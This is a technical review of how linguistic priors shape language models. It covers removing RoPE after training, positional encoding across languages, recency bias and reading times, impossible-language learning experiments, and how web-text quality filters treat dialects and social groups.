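Gelberg and colleagues tested whether a model still needs RoPE once it has learned to predict text. They trained models with half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens. One kept RoPE throughout, and another never had a position signal. For a third, they used their method, DroPE, removing RoPE after 14 billion tokens and training without it for the last 2 billion. By the end, the DroPE model predicted text as well as the model that kept RoPE and better than the one that never had a position signal.

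The researchers attribute the difference to the start of training. Token vectors are nearly alike at that point, so a model without position signals spreads its attention almost evenly over the text. The researchers prove that such a model can develop uneven attention only slowly at first. From the start, RoPE makes attention scores vary with the distance between tokens, so heads that attend to the previous token, for example, can develop sooner.

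DroPE also worked on existing models. SmolLM, an open model with 360 million parameters, had been trained on 600 billion tokens. After DroPE removed its position signal, the model regained over 95% of its benchmark performance with less than 5 billion tokens of further training.

Removing RoPE made models better at handling texts longer than those in training. In one test, half-billion-parameter models had to find the item that matched a given key in a text twice the training length. The DroPE model, which had its RoPE removed, succeeded in 41.6% of trials, and the model that never had a position signal succeeded in 36.2%. The ALiBi model and the RoPE model without any extension method never succeeded. RoPE therefore helped the model learn but later limited its ability to handle longer texts.

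These results suggest that a prior can be important during training without being necessary when the model is used. Similarly, the byte-level models trained with marks at the start of each subword kept their advantage after the marks were removed. This also makes priors hard to detect in a finished model. A DroPE model, for example, has no explicit position signal, even though RoPE influenced most of what it learned.

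The models in DroPE still get information about word order because they process text from left to right, and they needed further training to work with that information alone, so DroPE doesn't show that language models can do without word order. It is also consistent with the proof that a head without position signals can't always find the previous token. The proof covers every possible sequence, including those with repeated tokens, while a model with many layers may only need a method that works on ordinary text.

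### Whether languages with freer word order need position less

English relies heavily on word order to show who did what to whom. Many other languages mark these roles with word endings, which can let speakers rearrange words more freely. Linguists call this supposed exchange the trade-off hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a model design that depends on word position might suit English better than Basque or Hungarian.

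Ghosh, Vashishth and colleagues (2024), in *A Morphology-Based Investigation of Positional Encodings*, found evidence for this in 22 languages. They used existing BERT models, each trained on a single language. BERT is a masked model, which learns by filling in missing words and can see the text on both sides of a gap. The researchers set the models' absolute encodings to zero and then trained them further on five tasks. They measured the damage as

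relative drop = (score with positions − score without) / score without

They estimated how complex a language's word forms are from its type-token ratio, the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. The drop was smaller for languages with more complex word forms, with a rank correlation of about −0.88 for parsing (working out which word each word depends on) and −0.49 for recognising paraphrases. Chinese and Vietnamese, which have few or no endings, had the largest drops, while those for Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish were much smaller.

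Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, failed to find this pattern. They trained 21 masked models from scratch, three for each of seven languages, with absolute, relative or no position encodings. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Ghosh and colleagues | Tatariya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
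| Languages | 6 to 22, depending on the task | The same 7 for every task |
| When the models lost position | After their main training | Before any training |
| Measure of complex word forms | Variety of words | Variety of tokens, and of the tokens that can follow each one |
| Measure of free word order | The same variety of words | How unpredictable the order is in annotated sentences |

In the new models, the effect of position encoding depended mainly on the task. Parsing was drastically worse without it in every language. Even in Basque, which has flexible word order, the parsing score was 40 points lower without position encoding than with relative encoding. Position encoding mattered much less for sorting sentences by topic. Relative encodings generally worked best, with no clear link to a language's word forms or the flexibility of its word order.

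Ghosh and colleagues expected their pattern to get stronger when they removed position before the main training, but it seems to have disappeared. One reason may be that their models had already learned with positions. As with DroPE, what a trained model relies on can differ from what it needs to learn.

The pattern could also arise because models do worse at complex languages even with positions. Suppose an English parser scores 90 with positions and a Turkish one scores 70, and both score 45 without them. Relative to the score without positions, the drop is 1.0 for English and 0.56 for Turkish. Turkish appears to need position less, but only because its parser was worse to begin with. Tatariya and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in their parsing results.

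Complex word forms also don't reliably indicate free word order. Turkish has many endings, but on a measure of how unpredictable the order of subject and object is, it scores 0.31, much closer to English (0.20) than to Tamil (0.94). Even where words can move freely, the order of the tokens within each word is fixed. A model therefore still needs positional information to process a long Basque word, even if that word can appear in several places in a sentence. Languages with long words may need position more within words, which could offset a weaker need for it between words.

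The newer study is better designed for this question, but its negative result is not conclusive. With seven languages, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The models without positions also learned poorly in every language, which left little room for differences between languages to appear.

Neither study shows how left-to-right models behave. Without position encodings, a masked model treats its input as an unordered collection of tokens, but a left-to-right model still has some information about order because it processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work on English in which left-to-right models without position encodings remained competitive, while a masked model predicted text worse. The 40-point loss in Basque may therefore greatly overstate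 how much a current language model depends on explicit positions. It is still unknown whether RoPE or ALiBi suits English better than languages with freer word order.

### Whether a preference for recent words makes models more human-like

People quickly forget the exact words of a sentence, while a transformer can attend to every token in its input. A preference for recent words might therefore make a model behave more like a human reader. Researchers can test this with reading times, because people tend to spend longer on less predictable words. They compute each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and check how much surprisal improves statistical predictions of reading times.

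Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, did this with small models and six collections of English reading times. The score is the total improvement in log-likelihood, so higher means a closer fit to human readers:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| RoPE, no recency bias | 2,149 |
| RoPE, with ALiBi added after training | 2,088 |
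| ALiBi throughout, a slope of 1/256 in every head | 2,129 |
| ALiBi throughout, a slope of 1 in every head | 2,288 |
| ALiBi throughout, a different slope in each head | 2,553 |

ALiBi helped only when the model trained with it, and a mixture of slopes helped most. The mixture may let heads specialise. Heads with steep slopes attended most to the links between verbs and their subjects or objects, which tend to be short. A gentler slope worked as well or better for linking pronouns to the nouns they refer to, which are often further back. The gain probably comes from the recency bias and not from dropping RoPE, because the model with a slope of 1/256, which had no RoPE and almost no recency bias, scored close to the original.

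The improvement was uneven. About 60% of it came from one dataset, in which 14 people read an Agatha Christie novel, and there was almost none for newspaper editorials. The best model also predicted text better than the original model did. Small models that predict text better usually fit reading times better, so the bias may have helped by making a better language model rather than by imitating human memory.

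Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, separated these two effects. They trained small models on 10 million or 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters by about age 5 or age 12. Their bias multiplies each attention weight by a factor that shrinks with distance in the same way for every head. When this decay began immediately, the models learned worse and made spelling errors, apparently because it disrupted links between tokens of the same word. They then exempted the most recent 5 or 10 tokens from the decay, to mimic how human memory briefly retains the last few words almost perfectly.

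With this buffer, the models predicted text slightly better than otherwise identical models with perfect memory. On BLiMP, the test of English grammar, accuracy rose by 1.0 percentage points with the smaller training set and 2.3 with the larger one. The gains were clearest for fairly local patterns, such as subject-verb agreement. But the models with the buffer were worse at predicting reading times for both stories and newspaper articles.

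Thamma and Heilbron suggest that their result differs from Clark and colleagues' because ALiBi's biases are trainable, vary between heads and reach across many tokens, which makes them hard to compare with human memory. But Clark and colleagues used fixed slopes, and ALiBi still improved the fit when every head had a slope of 1. The studies also differed in the shape of the decay, the buffer and the amount of training text, and neither isolates which of these matters. A preference for recent words can evidently improve or worsen a model's match to human readers, depending on its form.

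The learning benefit may also be limited to small datasets. Thamma and Heilbron expect it to shrink in models trained on billions of words, since these can learn from the data that most grammatical links are short. This is consistent with the results of Karypis and colleagues, whose models developed a distance penalty when allowed to learn their own frequencies.

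## Whether transformers learn human-like languages more easily

If a preference for recent words helps a model learn grammar, transformers may learn human languages more easily than other conceivable ones. The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued instead, in a 2023 *New York Times* essay, that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well. If they are right, researchers can learn little about English or its speakers from a model's success with the language.

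An impossible language is one that no child could acquire in the normal way, though linguists don't agree on where the boundary lies. To test Chomsky's claim, researchers alter every sentence of a real text by a rule that no known language follows. They train identical models on the original and altered texts and compare how fast and how well each learns to predict new sentences from its own version. The usual score is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss per token in bits. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

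### One sentence in four impossible languages

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, altered about 100 million words of English in this way. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." into nine tokens, three of which ("books", "he" and "lf") make up the last word. Four of the alterations give these results:

| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Even-odd shuffle | Every other token, then the ones in between | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
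| Full reversal | All tokens in reverse order | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Token counting | Verb ending becomes a marker four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Word counting | Verb ending becomes a marker four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

The most drastic alteration shuffles each sentence at random. Another uses one arbitrary order for each sentence length, so all nine-token sentences are rearranged in the same way. In the control for the two counting languages, the marker "S", which indicates a singular verb, comes directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf."

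Kallini and colleagues trained five small GPT-2 models on each language. In every group, models trained on the unaltered or control version had the lowest perplexity. Random shuffles were hardest, then shuffles that depended on sentence length, then shuffles within short stretches of a sentence. The reversed languages came much closer to their control, and the counting languages nearly matched theirs.

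In the counting languages, models predicted the marker best when it directly followed the verb. They also did better at counting tokens than at counting words, even though a four-token rule can put the marker inside a word, as it does with "bookshelf". People are unlikely to count in tokens, so this preference comes from the tokenizer, not from any similarity to human learners.

### From easy learning to shared biases

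Researchers who see a human-like bias in such results rely on an argument with three premises:

1. The languages people speak reflect human learning biases.
2. How easily a model learns a language measures the model's own biases.
3. Models learn real languages more easily than altered ones.
4. Models therefore share some human learning biases.

Communication and historical accident shape human languages as well as learning, so a pattern may be absent because it is inconvenient to use rather than hard to learn. Direct evidence about people is scarce, since nobody could ethically raise a child on an impossible language. Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. But people may solve such tasks with general reasoning instead of the abilities that children use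 to acquire a language.

### Results beyond English

*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences. In 11 of them, the real language had lower average perplexity than every altered version throughout training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gaps tended to shrink as training went on, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese.

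Perplexity did not reliably separate real languages as a group from altered ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its tokens shuffled within groups of three. A classifier that used perplexity to tell real languages from altered ones had an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. However, each language had its own tokenizer, and perplexity is not comparable across tokenizers, so the comparisons within each language are more reliable.

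Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no general advantage for real languages, even when each was compared only with altered versions of itself. They trained GPT-2 models on nine languages and six alterations of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder. Full reversal made only two harder, and so did swapping the first and third words of each sentence.

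Tokenization may explain part of the disagreement. Ziv and colleagues used whole words as tokens, while GPT-2's tokenizer splits many words into pieces. When Kallini and colleagues reversed a sentence, they also reversed the pieces within words such as "bookshelf", so the model had to learn backwards spelling as well as backwards grammar. Ziv and colleagues doubt that their tokenizer affected comparisons within a language. The two studies also used different text, and only Kallini and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training.

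The count of 28 out of 54 also gives a negligible difference the same weight as a large one. The total computing time suggests that each condition had only one training run, so chance could have decided the close cases. The study is good evidence that GPT-2's preference depends on the setup, but weaker evidence that the preference doesn't exist.

### Rare word orders

Shuffled English is very far from any human language. Word-order universals, the patterns that the linguist Joseph Greenberg described in 1963, allow a subtler test. For example, languages that put the verb before the object, like English, usually have prepositions, while languages that put the object first, like Japanese, tend to place the equivalent words after the noun.

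*Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 and a masked language model on versions of English and Japanese that each broke one of five such patterns. For example, one version of English had "the house in" instead of "in the house" but still put verbs before objects.

By the end of training, the real language had significantly lower perplexity in only one of the ten comparisons. Over training as a whole, English was easier than all five of its altered versions, but Japanese was not significantly easier than any of its altered versions. A more direct test measured whether models preferred the word order they had been trained on to the opposite one, and models of the real languages did better in all ten comparisons. These tests treated repeated measurements of the same few models as separate observations, which makes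 the results look more certain than they are.

Errors in the altered text are a more serious problem. A program identified the phrases to swap, and human checkers found that 55% to 96% of its swaps were exactly right, depending on the pattern and language. Most of the errors were minor, but Xu and colleagues accept that they could explain some or all of the difference.

Alterations can also make a text easier to predict. Yang and colleagues rearranged noun phrases in four languages, producing sentences such as "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot." No known language uses this order, yet the altered text had lower perplexity than the original, probably because word order in real noun phrases varies. English usually puts the number before the adjective, but it also allows "a beautiful five days". Imposing any fixed order removes this variation, and even imposing the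 usual English order on English lowered perplexity.

A second test measured whether models preferred the word order in their training text. Models did better with natural order than with the two orders that no known language uses. In English and Chinese, however, they also did better with natural order than with three orders that do occur in human languages, so an order's absence from human languages doesn't fully explain why it was harder.

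### Whether the hard languages are just complicated

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. They argue that models often learn impossible languages, such as reversed English, about as easily as real ones, and that this rules them out as models of human learning. The languages that models do have difficulty learning are either random or more complex. Nine tokens can appear in 362,880 different orders, and a shuffle that depends on sentence length requires the model to learn a separate order for every length, which should be difficult for any learner, human-like or not.

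Futrell and Mahowald reply that Kallini and colleagues found every altered language harder to learn than its control. They add that models can share some human biases but not all, and can be informative even if they learn impossible languages. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) proposes using failures as well as successes to improve the models. For example, researchers could limit a model's memory, check whether it then better separates possible from impossible languages, and use the result to form hypotheses about human memory.

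The two sides are partly answering different questions. The results for shuffled English refute the claim that models learn everything equally well. But the small gaps for reversal and counting show that a model can learn human languages well without sharing the limits that linguists attribute to people.

In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Hunter (2024) identified a further problem with the counting test. Linguists contrast rules that count words with rules that depend on phrases. English turns "The dog will bark" into a question by moving the third word to the front, but in "The dog in the corner will bark" it moves the sixth. No fixed count works, because the rule depends on where the subject phrase ends.

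Kallini and colleagues instead compared a marker four words after the verb with one directly after it, so their result may reflect distance and not counting. Hunter proposes comparing the counting rule with one that puts the marker after the object:

| Count four words after the verb | Place after the object |
|---|---|
| He drink the tea at noon S | He drink the tea S at noon |
| He drink it with a little S cold milk | He drink it S with a little cold milk |

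This comparison would also need to control for distance, since the object in the second example ends just one word after the verb.

### Information locality

Kallini and colleagues suggested that the bias behind their results was for information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a measure called *m*-local entropy. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol when only the previous *m* − 1 symbols are known:

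*m*-local entropy = H(next symbol | previous *m* − 1 symbols)

Suppose that each text in a language records two coin tosses and writes each result twice, as in HHTT. Swapping the second and third letters of every text gives a second language, in which HHTT becomes HTHT. The swap is reversible, and a text in either language contains two bits of information. In the first language, a letter is followed by the same letter five times out of six, so knowing one letter leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty about the next, compared with one bit in the second language. The second language is therefore less local, though both are equally predictable to a learner that can use the whole text.

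Someya and colleagues applied reversible shuffles of this kind to English, which changed its local entropy but not its total information. Models' predictions got worse as local entropy rose, both in the shuffled English and in randomly generated artificial languages. The effect appeared in both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and needs no positional encoding. Locality also helps explain why reversed English is easy, since "drink" and "tea" are still next to each other when "drink tea" becomes "tea drink".

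McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested a more extreme case. They interleaved independent sequences, like combining "I drink tea" and "you eat rice" into "I you drink eat tea rice". In their languages, the last *k* symbols provided no information about the next one, for *k* from 1 to 8. GPT-2 still came within 1% of the lowest possible loss in every case, but it generally took longer as *k* increased. This suggests a bias that slows learning without limiting what the model can eventually learn, at least for languages with only six symbols.

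DeBERTa, a masked model, learned the interleaved languages as easily as their controls. GPT-2's bias may therefore come from predicting text from left to right, although the two models also encode position differently. Researchers often attribute the human preference for locality to limited memory. GPT-2's memory isn't limited in the same way, so it may share the preference for a different reason. Locality may not explain every preference, since Xu and colleagues' masked models also learned natural word orders more readily.

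### Larger models

Most of these studies used GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the comparison with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its control:

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
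| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Word counting | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| One order per length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages. But the Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on vast amounts of English before they were trained on the altered versions. They may have learned to convert the altered sentences back into familiar ones, which would show little about the biases of an untrained network. The four models also use different tokenizers, so the fairest comparison is within the Qwen family. Among the Qwen models, the gap for the language with one order per sentence length hardly changed between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and narrowed only at 14 billion.

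### Which design choices the studies vary

The experiments mostly change the language and keep the model's design fixed, so they can't show which design choice causes a preference. Kallini and colleagues also trained models without positional encodings, and the results supported their main findings. Together with the LSTM results, this suggests that explicit position signals are not the main source of the bias. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) found that GPT-2 learned English better than reversed English, while LSTMs showed little difference between the two. However, Wang and Ma trained only one model per condition.

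No study here changes only the tokenizer. Repeating the original experiment with whole words, subwords and bytes, using the same text and training settings, could show how much of the difficulty comes from breaking up words.

The order of the training text affects a network's apparent biases. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) trained three kinds of network on 96 artificial languages with different word orders. They presented the sentences either in random order or from shortest to longest, a rough imitation of how children may learn. They then correlated each word order's perplexity with its frequency among the world's languages. A negative correlation means common orders are easier.

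For LSTMs tested on short sentences, training on shorter sentences before longer ones changed this correlation from −0.14 to +0.16. For simple recurrent networks tested on slightly longer sentences, it went from −0.17 to +0.21. On the longest sentences, it stayed negative for all three kinds of network, including transformers (−0.19 and −0.18). The correlations are mostly weak, but the changes show that ease of learning depends on the training procedure as well as the network.

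Training on other data first can also change a model's bias. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on artificial structured data before English. Models preferred English to its altered versions with or without this earlier training, but it appeared to give them a bias that depended on text direction.

### Grammar and concepts

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not which concepts it forms. There is little direct evidence about concepts, but Kallini and colleagues provide some. They gave their models sentences with singular subjects and replaced some hidden states with those from matching sentences with plural subjects. If the model then preferred the plural marker, the replacement states carried information about number that the model used.

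All three models, the control and the two that had to count, used grammatical number in similar ways. The information stayed at the subject's position until about the third layer, then moved to the position just before the marker. The control model developed this mechanism earliest. The unnatural grammar rules therefore delayed but did not prevent the models' use of the concept.

Probes for phrase types, such as noun phrases, also worked about equally well on the reversed and counting models. The exception was the model trained on partially reversed English without positional encodings, on which the probes did worse for the first 2,000 of 3,000 training steps. Positional encodings may therefore help a model recognise phrases when the word order is unnatural.

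Evidence about word meanings is weaker. Jia and colleagues argue that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, but they classify a language as preserving meaning if its alteration follows a rule that a model could learn to undo. Their evidence comes from perplexity and from tests that disable or disturb parts of the model, neither of which shows whether a model trained on altered English relates "tea" to "coffee" as an ordinary model does. Even a random shuffle leaves "tea" in the same sentence as "drink", so a model could still learn a good deal about what the words mean, although it could not learn from word order whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog.

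## What text filters keep and remove

Developers also alter ordinary training text, mainly by leaving most of it out. The web archive Common Crawl contains spam, menus and error messages as well as prose, so developers use programs called filters to select the pages for training a model. Every filter encodes a linguistic prior, an assumption about what useful text looks like.

### From a web crawl to a training set

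Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a random sample of Common Crawl survived some widely used filters. The first three rows show what each filter leaves when it works alone, and the last two show complete pipelines:

| Filter | What it keeps | Text left |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Pages that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages with few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
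| Common words | Pages with at least two uses of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" or "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass a check for duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

A typical pipeline starts with language identification, which assumes that a page is in one language and in a form the classifier recognises. A page that mixes English and Spanish may get a low score for both.

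The next rules, on length, repetition and common words, are based on the assumption that useful text is continuous prose in full sentences. Along with spam, they can remove transcribed speech, which often has short sentences, and songs and prayers, which repeat lines on purpose.

Many pipelines then apply a blocklist, which rejects any page containing a listed word. This treats a word in advice about sexual health the same as one in pornography. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined how the blocklist behind C4, a popular cleaned version of Common Crawl, affected African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. The blocklist reduced C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but it removed 37% of the documents that a program had identified as African American Language. The program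 made many mistakes. Native speakers found features of the variety in fewer than half of the documents they checked, and many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so some of the 37% was probably spam.

The last step is usually a quality classifier, trained to tell examples of "good" text from ordinary web pages. For GPT-3, the good examples were books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had recommended. Other developers ask a language model to grade pages. For an Arabic training set, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes having a Qwen model rate 100,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then training a small classifier on the ratings. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality narrowly, as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training, and calls this only a proxy for benchmark scores.

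### Scoring a dialect post

A simple quality classifier gives each word or short phrase a weight, adds the weights up to get *z*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A phrase gets a positive weight if it is more common in the good examples than on ordinary web pages, and a negative one if it is less common. In African American Language, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. With invented weights, a post and a standard English paraphrase might score as follows:

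| Text | Weights | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You know he be driving all night | "you know" −0.9, "he be" −0.4, "all night" −0.3 | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| He often drives all night | "he often" +0.6, "drives" +0.2, "all night" −0.3 | +0.5 | 0.62 |

A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would discard the post and keep the paraphrase. Part of the difference between their scores comes from "you know", which speakers of every dialect use, so the classifier penalises conversational language as well as dialect. A dialect form that is very rare in both sets of examples would get a weight near zero and hardly affect the score.

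An oral-history transcript would also contain "you know" and many uses of "I", but its length might raise its score. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and applied it to opinion pieces from American high-school newspapers. First- or second-person pronouns lowered a piece's score by about 5 percentage points, and each doubling of length raised it by about 9. If this pattern held for other kinds of text, a 1,600-word interview would score about 35 points higher than a 100-word post with similar content.

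Real filters seem to favour transcripts over posts. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on African American Language from several sources, and 11 favoured transcripts of conversations over both tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the lyrics were much longer than the transcripts. Deas and colleagues suggest that the distinctive vocabulary of lyrics and social media plays a role. They also note that few such transcripts are available online, so few reach training sets even when filters favour them.

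### Whose writing counts as good

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the average scores of newspapers from 968 schools. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. Scores were about 1 point higher where home values were twice as high, and about 7 points higher in a wholly urban county than in a wholly rural one. Together, the characteristics of the school and its area explained 14% of the variation in scores.

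The filter's scores didn't match other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources had similar scores. For essays from an English proficiency test, the topic mattered far more than the examiner's mark, and essays about advertising scored especially high. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

Newer filters often have similar preferences. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so using formal reference works as examples doesn't always produce this bias. Documents identified as African American Language made up about 0.03% of FineWeb, a filtered web collection, but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, its subset with the strictest selection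 for educational value.

Developers also apply English standards of quality to text in other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifiers derived from English ones worked as well as multilingual ones and added no English-centred bias. However, the derived classifiers' scores shifted for languages outside their training data, so the same cut-off may be stricter for some languages than others.

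### An audit of four filters and three moderation models

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested whether filters flag some groups of people more than others. They took sentences from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl and identified mentions of gender and region of origin. They then ran four filters, along with three moderation models, which developers normally use to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged:

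| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Shutterstock (list of sexual words, used for C4) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 99.3 |
| Dolma (toxicity classifier) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT (abuse classifier) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard (moderation) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge (moderation) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (moderation) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 98.7 |

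Of the four filters, only the list of sexual words flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. All three moderation models also did.

These percentages do not apply to web text in general. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated them from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%. They add up to only 77% for cisgender mentions, so it is unclear which sentences the percentages refer to. The researchers had first applied rules that remove documents with few or short sentences, so the audit can't show what those rules exclude.

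The Central American figures need even more caution. Repetition is a more likely problem than a tiny sample, because although the study doesn't give the number of sentences, a rate of 0.2% is possible only with about 400 or more. The study found mentions partly by matching the names of countries and nationalities, and the United Nations regions it used put Mexico in Central America. If pornographic sites repeat a nationality as a label on many similar pages, the matching would collect hundreds of nearly identical sentences. That would explain why the list of sexual words and two of the moderation models flagged almost all the sentences while the list of slurs flagged almost none. The study's confidence intervals would not reveal this repetition because they treat every sentence as independent. Counting the distinct websites and matched words would show whether it occurred.

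Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that moderation models flagged, often because the sentences contained practical information or political opinions. These percentages probably overstate the error rate for all flagged text, because the researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them. The students' standards were unusual for a training set. For example, they would have kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it could make sex workers less visible.

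### Why quality classifiers help

Developers keep using quality classifiers because they usually improve models. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens did better on eight common tasks when the training text was filtered than when it was randomly selected.

The usual explanation is that a classifier finds web pages similar to the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study first released in October 2025, show that this is only partly right. An ideal classifier ranks a page by a ratio:

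ratio = probability among the good examples / probability on the ordinary web

Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the good examples and 4% of the web, and another makes up 0.1% of the good examples and 0.01% of the web. The first kind is 20 times as common among the good examples, but the ratio of its share of the good examples to its share of the web is 0.5, and the second kind's ratio is 10. The classifier scores the second kind higher because it is so rare on the web.

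In their experiments, models with 350 million parameters generally answered more science questions correctly as the filter became stricter. But with most sets of good examples, a very strict filter made the models worse at predicting those examples. Training on filtered text could also work better than training on the filter's target. The researchers used one round of filtering to build a large "good" collection, and a model trained directly on it scored 50.1%. They then used that collection as the target for a second filter, and a model trained on the top 1% of the web selected by that filter scored 53.8%.

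Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filters help mainly by removing bad text. But which text counts as bad depends on the tests. The parts of the good examples that the classifier rated highest were also the most similar to the science questions, so the filter may simply have favoured text that helps with exams. Removing an interview would not lower a model's score on such a test, even if the interview contained the only description of an event.

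### When larger models do better without filters

If filters discard useful text along with the bad, a model with enough capacity and training might do better when trained on the unfiltered text. Mohri and colleagues tested this by training models of different sizes on a pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on the five filtered versions of it, repeating the text for as long as it helped.

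The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without filtering. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered pool eventually gave the lowest loss. The test text was clean and partly educational, so also training on badly written text, much of it not in English, had made these larger models better at predicting good prose.

Large models could also use text that people wouldn't want to read. Adding pages with their words in random order improved a model with 330 million parameters after enough training, even when there was more shuffled text than text in the original pool. Related words still appear together in these pages, as in the shuffled English described earlier. Adding random strings of letters did little harm to large models.

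The comparison favours the unfiltered pool in one respect, because DCLM-Baseline's filters left only about 14 million tokens, which the models had to read hundreds of times. The results therefore apply when text is scarce and computation is plentiful, which is not yet the case for most developers. A billion-parameter model had to read the 670-million-token pool about once to beat the RefinedWeb version, but it had to read a pool of 10 billion tokens about ten times. Extrapolating from models of up to 7 billion parameters, Mohri and colleagues predict that an unfiltered crawl of 240 trillion tokens would become the better choice at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite.

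The study also tested only standard transformers that had not been trained to follow instructions, and its text came from before 2023, when the web contained less AI-generated writing. Unfiltered text would be more harmful if it were often false, but in a small check of pages related to exam questions, those supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one.

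### Whether filtering changes concepts

An audit can show that a filter removes dialect or mentions of a group, but not what a model fails to learn as a result. To find that out, researchers train otherwise identical models with and without the removed text.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a classifier to recognise medical content and used it to filter FineWeb-Edu, removing either whole documents or single tokens within them. They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text. Removing tokens worked better than removing documents. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On non-medical subjects it scored about as well as its unfiltered counterpart,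 except in biology, where it was slightly worse.

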